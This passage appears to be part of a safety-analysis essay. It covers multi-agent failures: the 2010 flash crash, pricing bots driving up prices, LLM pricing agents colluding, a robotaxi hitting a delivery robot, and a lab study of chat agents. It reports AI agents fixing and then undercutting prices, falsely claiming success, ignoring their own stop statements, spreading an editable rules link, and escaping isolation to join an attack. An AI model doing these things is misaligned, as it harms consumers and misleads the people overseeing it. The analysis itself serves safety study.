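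Aldrich and colleagues found that the separation continued after the pause. Orders on the Nasdaq exchange for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 usually responded to E-mini prices within 7 or 8 milliseconds. For several minutes after trading resumed they did not, and the normal relationship returned only at about 2:55. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrage traders had reached their risk limits. They also found that trade reports were increasingly delayed during the crash, and that prices recovered soon after the system began marking these reports as delayed. This timing makes it harder to attribute the whole recovery to the pause, although they call the finding preliminary.

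The arbitrage findings add another group of traders to the control structure. These traders kept stock and futures prices aligned for profit and had no duty to continue. An analyst who included only the fund, the fast traders and the exchange would miss that both markets depended on them.

The best-supported claims in the interaction account are that programs doing what their owners intended affected one another through the market, and that the fast traders could hold only a small fraction of what the fund was selling. The fund's selling rule is also well documented, and it implies that resales sped up the program. Nobody has measured how much of the fall this acceleration caused. Aldrich and colleagues found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data and built a simulation in which a large sale in similar conditions produces a crash. That makes the explanation plausible but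 doesn't exclude others. The researchers could not rerun the day with a slower seller and had no access to the designs of the programs that were trading. Even a complete record of orders does not show what a program would have done in different circumstances.

### Later safeguards and AI traders

The United States already had circuit breakers, which halt the whole stock market after a large fall. They were not triggered on 6 May because the Dow Jones index fell slightly less than 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have stopped trading. Regulators later lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20% (Fortune, 2020). A fall the size of the 2010 one would now pass the first threshold.

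In June 2010 the SEC also approved a trial of pauses for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, its main exchange would stop trading it for five minutes, and all other exchanges would have to stop too. This addressed the gap that Accenture's orders had apparently gone through. Price bands for each share later replaced these pauses.

Donohue warned that halting individual shares could create new problems. An index needs a price for each of its members, and index providers had not yet decided what to do if several large companies' shares stopped trading at once. Traders in the E-mini would then be relying on a partly outdated index. A new safety constraint changes the feedback that other controllers receive, so it needs a hazard analysis too.

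The fund's program in 2010 followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, but programs that learn their own strategies would be harder to examine in advance. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react in similar ways under stress, which would make shocks worse. It also warned that a program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. These warnings were about future trading, and the 2010 crash required neither learning nor any intention to cause it.

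Market-wide pauses do not require anyone to predict which of these things will happen, because they respond to prices whatever the cause. They are less useful against harm that builds up without a sudden fall in prices, such as when software gradually raises prices.

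## Pricing programs that push up each other's prices

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Their prices kept rising by more than 25% a day, with no pause like the one in the futures market to stop them. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, found the listings when a member of his lab wanted to buy a copy, and he described the episode in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

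The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were evidently using programs to set their prices. Eisen kept checking the page until he had worked out both rules. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program reset its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

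At this rate, a $50 book costs about $540 after ten rounds and $675,000 after forty. The price reaches the peak of $23,698,655.93 after about 55 rounds, since ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 50) ÷ ln(1.268) ≈ 55. At one round a day, that takes less than eight weeks. Eisen doesn't give the book's starting price, but the rules fit the prices he recorded. On his second day of watching, the more expensive copy rose to $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds bring it to $23.7 million, the peak on 18 April.

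If one seller charges *a* times the other's price and the other charges *b* times the first's, each round of repricing multiplies both prices by *ab*. Prices grow without limit if *ab* is greater than one, stay constant if it equals one, and shrink towards zero if it is less than one.

Neither seller could tell from its own multiplier whether prices would rise or fall. If profnath's rival had also charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, prices would have halved in about 200 rounds. But under profnath's rule, prices grow whenever the rival charges over about 0.17% more than profnath, because 1 ÷ 0.9983 is about 1.0017.

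Each rule made sense for its owner. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He thinks bordeebook had no copy and relied on its many good ratings to attract a buyer. To fill an order, it would have had to buy the book from another seller, so it needed to charge more than that seller did. Together, the two rules were an unsafe combination of control actions. Each program used the other's price as a guide to the book's value, although that price was mostly a result of the program's own earlier updates, much as trading volume in the 2010 crash partly reflected the fund's own sales.

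On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, presumably because somebody had noticed. Either seller could have prevented the spiral by setting a maximum price, without knowing anything about the other's program. The episode did little harm, since used copies cost as little as $35.54 and nobody was going to pay millions by mistake. Software that adds a few cents to the price of something people have to buy can cost them more, and the increase is harder to notice.

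### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the study in an article with the same title.

No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from each station's pricing patterns. They examined how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to the oil price and to the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week when it changed most clearly. A single change could have many explanations, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures changed within four weeks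 of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. A capable new manager, for example, might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used the decisions of the brands' headquarters, which can help stations adopt and so make adoption more likely whether or not a station has a new manager. These decisions were not public either, so the researchers estimated them from the share of each brand's stations that had adopted. The method would still mislead if a brand introduced the software together with another pricing change. But a brand-wide change should also raise margins at stations without local competitors, and the study found no such rise.

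| Stations | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | Up about 15% |
| Stations with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, where only some adopt | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, where all adopt | Up almost 40% |

A 40% rise in margins increases the price by a much smaller percentage. In an earlier working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 38%, which came to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank.

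Better demand forecasting would have helped isolated stations too, so the pattern suggests the software weakened competition. The researchers also found a plausible mechanism. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station was more likely to immediately cut its own price when a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

Faster responses discourage price cuts. Suppose two fuel stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €10 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 200 litres an hour, earning €16, until the other matches the cut. Each then sells 100 litres an hour and earns €8. If both prices return to their original level a day after the first cut, the cut pays only if the rival takes more than six hours to respond. Compared with not cutting, the first station earns €48 more over the day if the rival responds after twelve hours,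 but about €47 less if it responds after six minutes. Software that learns from results could therefore learn not to cut prices, without exchanging messages with anyone.

The stations could respond this quickly because, since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes to a public authority in real time so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. The same data give every pricing program immediate feedback on its rivals. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, which would fit slow learning.

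The exact size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. The working paper used three measures instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the average increase at 9%. A critical review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), rated a 2020 version of the study as only "weak positive" evidence. Some later work still quotes the early figures. For example, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives 28% for two-station markets.

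Clark and Ershov also point out that nobody knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, one company may have designed both programs, and the case would be weaker evidence about separately designed agents. In laboratory experiments, researchers can choose which programs compete.

### Language models as competitors

Earlier laboratory studies used learning programs that often needed long training and that competitors might exploit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models could avoid both problems. In an influential experiment by Fish and colleagues, two firms run by GPT-4 soon charged more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. But both firms used the same model, which real competitors may not do.

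In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed language models from four companies. In each simulated market, four firms sold similar products that cost 1.00 to make. One model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The models chose prices at the same time in each of 200 periods. They could see everyone's prices for the last 20 periods, their own sales and profits, and short notes they had written to themselves. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them how customers would respond to prices.

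Lee measured the results against two calculated prices. At the competitive price, 1.33, no firm can gain by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, 2.05, the four firms together earn the most. Holding the monopoly price is difficult because a firm that drops to 1.50 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. Lee's main measure is

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

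The index is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. The table gives the average index over 20 runs, with the average price in brackets. All four firms used the same model in the diagonal cells. In the other cells, two firms used one model and two used the other.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72% (2.29) | 92% (2.08) | 73% (1.82) | 35% (2.06) |
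| **Claude** | | 79% (1.91) | 33% (1.56) | −4% (1.55) |
| **DeepSeek** | | | 24% (1.51) | −11% (1.55) |
| **GPT** | | | | −15% (2.62) |

The figure for GPT alone is negative because prices in most of those runs drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides.

A company that tested DeepSeek only against other copies of DeepSeek would have seen fairly competitive prices, with half the runs ending near the competitive level. Against Gemini, the DeepSeek firms earned 87% on the same index. Lee attributes this to how the models began. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average, and rarely changed its price after about 30 periods, so the market settled at a high level. The DeepSeek firms then charged 1.79 on average, compared with Gemini's 1.85, and took more of the profit. An investigator who blamed the high prices on the firm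 that profited most would therefore pick the wrong one.

Mixing models did not always raise prices. With one firm per model, the index averaged only 2%. Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall, and no particular pairing had a significant effect after the main correction for multiple tests. The results are better evidence that the counterpart matters than that any particular pair is dangerous. Lee used each company's cheapest model and a single prompt, and expects the ranking to change as companies update their models.

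Even knowing the counterpart's model and prompt may not be enough to predict the outcome. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price each period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary of their own past profits, and periodically set the odds of charging each price, moved towards competitive prices against copies of themselves. When the researchers combined the two approaches, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. They conclude that auditors need to examine how a company deploys an agent, as well as its prompt and model.

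Agents that can write to each other may fix prices openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, had three models run competing vending machines and let them email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. In other Andon Labs simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8 (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*).

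### Doubts about real markets

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices are much harder to sustain when sellers differ in the ways that real companies do. They used agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to value long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one of them valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. The increase was 36% with three sellers, but only 11% with four and 3% with five.

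But differences between models did not always help. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. *Institutional AI* (2026) had pairs of firms choose quantities instead of prices and scored the severity of their collusion. Pairs of models from different companies averaged about 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. A written ban on collusion barely changed the overall average, but enforcement from outside the models reduced it considerably.

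These findings are compatible with Lee's because agents' goals, information and models can vary separately. Two companies' agents could differ in all three or only in model. Having four sellers weakened the effect in one experiment but not in Lee's Claude markets, so the number of competitors is not a reliable safeguard either.

People may also override the software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), human participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The experiment found only limited evidence that algorithms encouraged collusion, partly because participants overrode the algorithms and undercut their prices. The paper describes this result as a possible lower bound on the risk, since companies would adopt the software more readily if they believed it was profitable. The German software companies told customers that most adopters let the programs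 run without intervening.

Keppo and colleagues note that companies began using language models for pricing too recently to have produced much public data. The petrol study is therefore still the better evidence that pricing software can raise real prices, and the experiments are better evidence that programs with different designs can push up each other's prices. Neither shows how often language-model agents do this in real markets.

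### When the owner has nothing to complain about

The petrol market is awkward for hazard analysis because the software may be doing exactly what its owner bought it to do. Suppose a station owner's analyst began STPA with a list of the station's own losses. Where every station had adopted, the list might look like this, with one loss added for drivers:

| Loss | Who bears it | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
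| The station sells fuel below cost | Station owner | Unlikely, since margins rose |
| The station loses its customers to a rival | Station owner | Unlikely, since it could match cuts at once |
| The station is fined for price-fixing | Station owner | Unlikely without an agreement between sellers |
| Customers pay more than they would if stations competed | Drivers | Yes, if the study is right |

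Without the last row, the analyst would find nothing wrong. Counting legal penalties among the owner's losses doesn't solve the problem, because competition law in most countries targets agreements. Clark and Ershov observe that a company would generally not break the law by deciding on its own to adopt pricing software.

Prices can rise without collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes a market in which one seller can change its prices faster than the other. The slower seller knows that the faster one will undercut any reduction, so it has less reason to make one. The faster seller then needs to charge only slightly less than the slower one, and both charge more than before. An analyst who looked only for secret coordination would miss this cause of higher prices.

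STPA does not require such a narrow list, because customers have a stake in the market too. But the method usually defines a hazard as a state the designers would never want, and that test is unreliable when the designers work for someone who profits from the state. The analyst should apply the test to everyone affected. The hazard could then be that every station within reach keeps its price well above the competitive level. "Well above" needs a definition, and outside a simulation nobody knows the exact competitive price. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by comparing markets where every station had adopted a pricing program with markets where none had.

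A station that holds its price does little harm if its neighbour cuts, because drivers can go next door, but if both hold, drivers have nowhere cheaper to go. The owner will not learn of this harm from the usual feedback, since rising margins look like success. A more useful test would simulate price cuts by a rival and record whether the program always matches them immediately. Lee's results suggest repeating the test with several models as the rival.

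The owner also has little reason to fix what the test finds. The rental company had a reason to change its device, because its customers were among those stuck on the ferry. But a station that stops matching price cuts may lose business, so someone other than the sellers may have to impose the constraint.

Outsiders can bear losses that have nothing to do with prices. Suppose two companies' AI agents book restaurants for their users. Each agent reserves tables at five restaurants and cancels four of them an hour before dinner. Other diners find every restaurant fully booked, and the restaurants have empty tables that evening. The agents' users always get a table and are satisfied, so neither company would find the hazard by asking its own users what went wrong.

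## A robotaxi and a delivery robot collide in Los Angeles

The harm in the pricing cases built up over weeks or months, but two machines on a street can collide within seconds. On the evening of 27 December 2024, a driverless taxi from Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot at an intersection in Los Angeles. Nobody was reported hurt. In Kopeikin's terms, the machines met in the field, since nobody had designed them to work together.

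There appears to have been no independent investigation. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video from social media and includes statements from both companies. It is the only source for *Incident 881* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The other main source on the collision is the crash report that Waymo sent to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces its text.

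### The two accounts

According to Waymo's report, the car was heading east at 6:59 p.m. and signalling a right turn on a green light. The robot was on the crosswalk, where the pedestrian signal showed a steady red hand. It stopped in the leftmost lane, apparently of the road the car was entering, and the car began to turn into the rightmost lane. The robot then started moving again, and the front of the car hit it. NHTSA removes street names from public reports, but FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot versus robot* places the collision at La Cienega Boulevard and Melrose Avenue.

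The video, as TechCrunch describes it, shows a manoeuvre that Waymo's report omits. The robot had reached the curb, backed up a little to correct its position, and was moving towards the ramp when the car hit it. The robot may have stopped twice, first in the left lane and then at the curb. The omission matters because a driver, human or not, can more easily anticipate a robot that continues across a street than one that reaches the far side and reverses.

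| | Waymo's report to NHTSA | TechCrunch's report |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed at contact | 4 mph | 4 mph, after hard braking |
| Damage | Both machines | Neither machine |
| Robot's last stop | In the leftmost lane | At the curb |
| Robot's signal | Steady red hand | Unclear from the video |
| How the car classified the robot | Not mentioned | As an inanimate object |
| Remote human | None responsible for driving the car; the robot's supervisor is not mentioned | A supervisor had remote control of the robot |

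Both speed figures come from Waymo, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A speed of 4 mph is a brisk walking pace, but neither account gives the car's speed before it braked. The claim that the signal showed a red hand also comes from Waymo. Even if it is correct, the robot may have entered the crosswalk before the hand appeared. The disagreement about damage remains unexplained.

Serve confirmed that the robot was under "remote supervisor control", which the company still used when its robots crossed intersections. The phrase could mean that a person was steering the robot, or only watching and able to intervene. If the supervisor was steering, the collision involved one AI agent and one remote-controlled machine, which makes it weaker evidence about how two AI agents interact.

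### A short STPA

The losses to avoid are injury and damage. The car was empty and any damage was minor, but in STPA the analyst assumes worst-case surroundings, such as a person walking beside the robot. The hazard is that the car and the robot move into the same part of the turning lane at the same time.

At least three controllers could have contributed to the collision. No public account mentions a direct link between the two companies' machines, so each side probably had to rely on watching the other. The car's turn signal was an exception, since it has a standard meaning and would have shown anyone who saw it where the car was going. Neither account mentions a similar signal from the robot.

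| Controller | Actions | What it could observe of the other side | What it may have assumed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driving software | Turn, wait, brake | The robot's position and movement | The robot would stay where it had stopped | What movement it predicted, and when it began to brake |
| The robot's remote supervisor | Move, stop or reverse the robot | Presumably, whatever the robot's cameras showed | The lane was clear, or the car would wait | Whether the supervisor saw the car, and who ordered the last movement |
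| The robot's own software | Possibly the same actions | Presumably, whatever its sensors detected | Unknown | Whether it could stop the robot without the supervisor |

Waymo's spokesperson told TechCrunch that the car had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that its software is more cautious around pedestrians and children. That classification doesn't by itself explain the collision. A cardboard box and a delivery robot are both inanimate, but only the robot can start moving again. The public statements leave open whether Waymo's software made that distinction. They also give no reason to think the car would have treated a person in the robot's place the same way.

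If the robot had stopped clear of the turning lane, the car and the robot each had two relevant choices:

| | Robot stays where it is | Robot moves into the turning lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Car waits** | No contact, but each may be waiting for the other | No contact |
| **Car turns** | No contact | Contact |

The lower-right entry is the unsafe combination. The robot had reason to move on, whatever the pedestrian signal showed, because it could not safely remain in the road. The car had reason to turn if the robot was going to stay put. In Waymo's account, the robot stopped, the car went ahead, and only then did the robot restart. This order made both choices look safer than they were. In STPA's terms, the robot stopped for too short a time, and the car turned while the robot could still enter the car's path.

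Two loss scenarios fit the public facts, and both could be true. In one, Waymo's software detected the robot correctly but interpreted its stop as giving way, so the software's process model was wrong. In the other, the robot had missed the ramp, and the supervisor was concentrating on lining it up with the curb and did not notice the car.

Each scenario suggests a constraint that one company could adopt alone. Waymo could require its cars to assume that any stopped robot in or beside a crosswalk may start moving again, and to wait or leave it enough room. A broken-down robot might then hold up a line of traffic. Serve could require its robots to check for turning vehicles before moving off again or reversing, but a robot that waits too long in the road is in danger from other drivers. A shared signal meaning "I am waiting for you" would reduce both problems, but the two companies, and eventually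 their competitors, would have to give it the same meaning.

To find out which scenario happened, an investigator would need the car's record of its predictions and the robot's record of what its supervisor saw and ordered. Those records belong to different companies. Both companies confirmed to TechCrunch that they had been in touch to avoid similar problems, but the article gives no details of what they shared or changed.

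After the impact, the machines stayed locked together for about a minute before separating. TechCrunch could not establish whether people had to help either of them. An analysis that ended at the impact would miss this stage, when the wrong machine moving first could have caused more damage.

### Two cars with one owner

Waymo owned both cars in a December 2025 collision in San Francisco, so the records were not divided in this way. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports the company's account that two empty cars touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. A third Waymo car could not get past, and a human driver was stuck behind it. Waymo's roadside team eventually drove the vehicles back to their depot manually.

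The video that made the episode famous shows only the aftermath. It doesn't establish which car moved into the other or explain why both then stayed where they were. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* suggests that Waymo may program its cars to wait for an employee after any contact, or that one car would have had to reverse illegally, but these are guesses. If the first is right, the cars blocked the only way out of a street by following a rule that makes sense for a single damaged car.

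Ahmed Banafa, an engineering and technology commentator at San José State University, told Zhou that human drivers resolve such situations with eye contact and body language, whereas each automated car acts independently to stay safe. His explanation is plausible, but he had not examined the cars' records. Common ownership didn't prevent the contact, and Waymo cars had obstructed one another before. In April 2024, six of them blocked traffic heading for a San Francisco highway ramp.

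Common ownership does make the problem easier to study and correct. Waymo could compare the two cars' records, replay the encounter in simulation with either car behaving differently, and change the software in both. It could decide which car should reverse, or have its cars send one another their planned movements. Whether it did any of this after the San Francisco contact is not public.

Another Waymo problem that year shows how much an owner can learn from its own software history. A recall report that NHTSA published describes cars that drove on when they should have waited for a stopped school bus, because the software had determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move. The report traces this behaviour to a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

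Waymo could link the behaviour to the release because it knew what had changed and when. A delivery company whose robots met the same cars would not have had that information, and might have noticed the change only after enough encounters to see a pattern.

### Other encounters between companies

No later collision between automated vehicles from different companies appears to be publicly documented, but there is one claim of a near miss, in Austin in February 2026. Benzinga's *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* describes a video from a passenger in a Tesla robotaxi, in which a Waymo car turns onto the road and seems to cross the yellow lines. The passenger credited the Tesla with avoiding a collision. Waymo had not responded when the article appeared, and the video can't show what the Waymo car had detected or was about to do.

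An older report also offers little evidence. In 2015, a Google test car allegedly cut in front of a Delphi Automotive test car, which abandoned a lane change, according to Fortune (2015). Fortune cited Reuters, whose source was a Delphi employee riding in the Delphi car.

Public reports since the Los Angeles collision include no other documented collisions of this kind and one unconfirmed near miss. This doesn't show that such encounters are rare, because nobody seems to track them systematically. Federal crash data don't have to include near misses, and may list collisions without any sign that both sides were automated.

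### What crash forms reveal about the other party

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The form covers the reporting company's vehicle in detail, including whether its automation was on. The version in use at the time of the Los Angeles collision, defined in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, had no field for whether the other party was driving itself.

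| Field | What it records | Does it identify an automated counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash With | A category such as passenger car, SUV, pedestrian, animal or "Other, see Narrative" | No. Another company's robotaxi would be a passenger car or an SUV |
| Driver / Operator Type | Who, if anyone, was responsible for driving the reporting company's vehicle | No. It has a value for remote operators, but not for those of the other party |
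| Other Reporting Entities | Any other company that should report the same crash | Sometimes |
| Same Incident ID | A code that links reports of the same crash | Sometimes |
| Narrative | A free description | Only if the company mentions it |

Waymo's report on the Los Angeles collision lists the other party as "Other, see Narrative". The narrative calls it a delivery robot, so a reader of the text would probably realise that it was automated, but someone sorting thousands of reports by category would not. Zhou notes that Waymo alone reported more than 1,400 crashes between July 2021 and mid-November 2025, in data that did not separate crashes with automated vehicles from crashes with human drivers.

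The two linking fields help only if another company also has to report. Even then, two linked reports may describe two automated vehicles or the same vehicle twice, because a carmaker and the supplier of its driving system, for instance, can both be responsible for one vehicle. NHTSA also warns that companies reporting the same crash may enter different values.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the reporting rules in June 2025. It encourages companies to cite the number of another report on the same crash, but doesn't require them to. An impact counts as a crash only if it causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. If TechCrunch was right that the Los Angeles collision caused no damage, a similar collision today would not need a report. The San Francisco contact wouldn't need one either, if it left no mark.

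When damage is minor, the duty to report a crash can also depend on which machine hit the other. Suppose a delivery robot drives into the side of a stationary robotaxi and causes $300 of damage, with no injuries. The taxi company must report damage under $1,000 only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck something else. If the robot counts as a vehicle, the company may not have to report the crash. The robot's owner may have no duty to report it either, because the order defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for public roads, and a sidewalk robot may fall outside that definition.

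State records do not clearly supply the missing information. A collision form that Waymo filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles has columns for two vehicles but only one box for recording whether a vehicle was in autonomous or conventional mode.

Even a crash between two cars in the same fleet can be hard to recognise. In notes on its safety data, Waymo (2025) explains that one federal report covers two of its cars, one of them legally parked, and that it lists the crash in two rows. A researcher who hasn't read the note might mistake the second row for an error and delete it.

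Researchers who use the data routinely delete duplicate reports. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, had to discard about a quarter of the automated-vehicle crash reports as duplicates. This avoids counting a crash twice, but if two companies' vehicles collided and each company filed a report, discarding one could remove the only evidence that both vehicles were automated.

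Adding a field to crash reports for whether the other party was automated, and who operated it, would fix much of this. The companies could often fill it in from their camera footage or from details exchanged after the crash. Reported collisions between automated machines could then be counted, but their rate would still be unknown, because most companies don't publish how far their vehicles travel and crash reports don't record how often two companies' machines meet without touching.

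## Six AI agents on two models in a live laboratory

Two different companies hold the records from the two machines in Los Angeles. Agents that work through chat and email leave fuller records, and in February 2026 researchers set up six of them in a laboratory and could check their logs. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what the agents did to people and to one another over two weeks.

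Each agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging accounts. Each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer where it could run commands and edit files, including those that held its own instructions. The agents communicated with people and one another by email and Discord, a group chat service. By default, OpenClaw prompted them every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, and they could schedule jobs for themselves. Twenty AI researchers sent the agents requests, some ordinary and some meant to make them fail.

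People still initiated most of the agents' actions. Scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade partway through the study, and the agents rarely created any unless their owner told them to. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels.

### How separate the agents were

An owner, in this study, is the person who configures an agent and controls its machine.

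| Agent | Model | Owner | Chat server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | Chris's |
| Flux | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | Chris's |
| Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | "Danny", an invented person | Chris's |
| Quinn | Kimi K2.5 | Avery | Chris's |
| Doug | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | Andy's |
| Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | Andy's |

The agents were separately designed only in part. Their models came from two developers, Moonshot AI and Anthropic, and the agents had different owners and instructions. But they all ran on one framework, and one research group set them up. Agents on different models were also on different chat servers. Where the case studies name two agents that affected each other, both ran on the same model and usually had the same owner.

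The study includes one brief contact with an agent from outside the laboratory. After Ash posted about deleting a confidential email on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the outside agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. Shapira and colleagues do not identify the outside agent's model or owner, and the agent's post has since disappeared.

### Conversations that kept going

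The researchers made four attempts to get agents stuck in a loop, each more demanding than the last. The first two involved only Ash. In the third, a researcher who owned neither agent asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash correctly described the confusion but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

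In the fourth attempt, the researcher asked Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation became a joint project in which the agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

In the February version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that this lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The later web version instead gives about one hour, after which the agents cancelled their own relay jobs. The team checked the web version against the logs, so the shorter figure is probably right. Even 60,000 tokens would cost only 60 cents at $10 per million, but nothing in the researcher's request would have limited the cost.

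A false alarm prompted the experiment. An owner who could read the chat saw agents replying to each other, concluded that they were in an endless loop, and shut Flux down. But a person had kept the conversation going by posting every few messages.

### The relay as a control structure

One loss in the relay case is that an owner pays for computing that the owner never requested. Another is that the agents are too busy to do the owner's work. The hazard is that two agents keep each other working with nothing to make them stop. The control structure has these links:

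| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ash and Flux | Instructions, permissions and, if necessary, a shutdown |
| Researcher | Ash and Flux | The request to answer each other |
| Ash | Flux | Replies and new questions |
| Flux | Ash | Replies and new questions |
| Ash and Flux | Their scheduled jobs | Commands to start or stop |
| Scheduled jobs | Ash and Flux | Prompts to look for new messages |
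| Ash and Flux | Owner | Whatever the owner happens to read in the chat |

The last row is the weakest, because no automatic alert about cost appears in the account. The researcher's row is also a problem, because the researcher could start the exchange but was not responsible for the bill.

The two agents' choices combine as follows:

| | Flux answers every message | Flux leaves a message unanswered |
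|---|---|---|
| **Ash answers every message** | The exchange has no end | The exchange stops |
| **Ash leaves a message unanswered** | The exchange stops | The exchange stops |

The upper-left entry is the unsafe combination of control actions. Answering every message is acceptable for an agent that deals with people, because people eventually stop writing.

In the loss scenario, someone who owns neither agent asks both to reply to each other and sets no end point. Each agent's scheduled job checks for new messages and finds one because the other agent has just replied. Their joint project keeps giving them more to discuss. The owner glances at the chat, sees two agents collaborating, and lets them continue. In the laboratory the agents stopped after an hour, but in the worst case they could continue through a holiday weekend on a much more expensive model.

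A suitable safety constraint is that an agent must not send more than a set number of automatic replies to another agent without its owner's approval. Either owner could enforce this alone, since the exchange ends when one agent stops replying. The limit has to be in the software around the model, because an agent may not stop when it says it will. In another case, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied to the next person who wrote. Scheduled jobs also need an expiry date, or a job like Flux's could restart the conversation later. A reply limit could cut off two agents halfway through handing over a task, so an agent should warn its counterpart before reaching the limit.

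The diagram includes only the links that the researchers knew about, but a control structure must also allow for links that nobody intended. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another in July 2026 even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

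### Advice, good and bad

Agents can pass on a useful method, a dangerous document or a warning through the same chat channel. Doug, for example, had learned to download research papers, but Andy's other agent, Mira, had not. When asked to share the skill, Doug assumed that Mira's machine was set up like its own. Mira had no web browser. Its first download was suspiciously small, so it checked the file and found that the website had blocked the request. After several exchanges, Doug suggested a different address, which worked.

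This is cognitive alignment, one of Kopeikin's nine dynamics, and it succeeded because Mira checked the result instead of reporting that the download had finished. Elsewhere in the study, agents often reported success they had not achieved. Another agent that relied on such a report would form a wrong process model even though the message arrived intact.

Ash passed on a more dangerous item, a link it kept to rules for running the chat server. A person other than Ash's owner could edit those rules at any time. Without being told to, Ash shared the link with Jarvis and explained the rules, so whoever edited them could then influence both agents. The case study does not record that Jarvis acted on the link.

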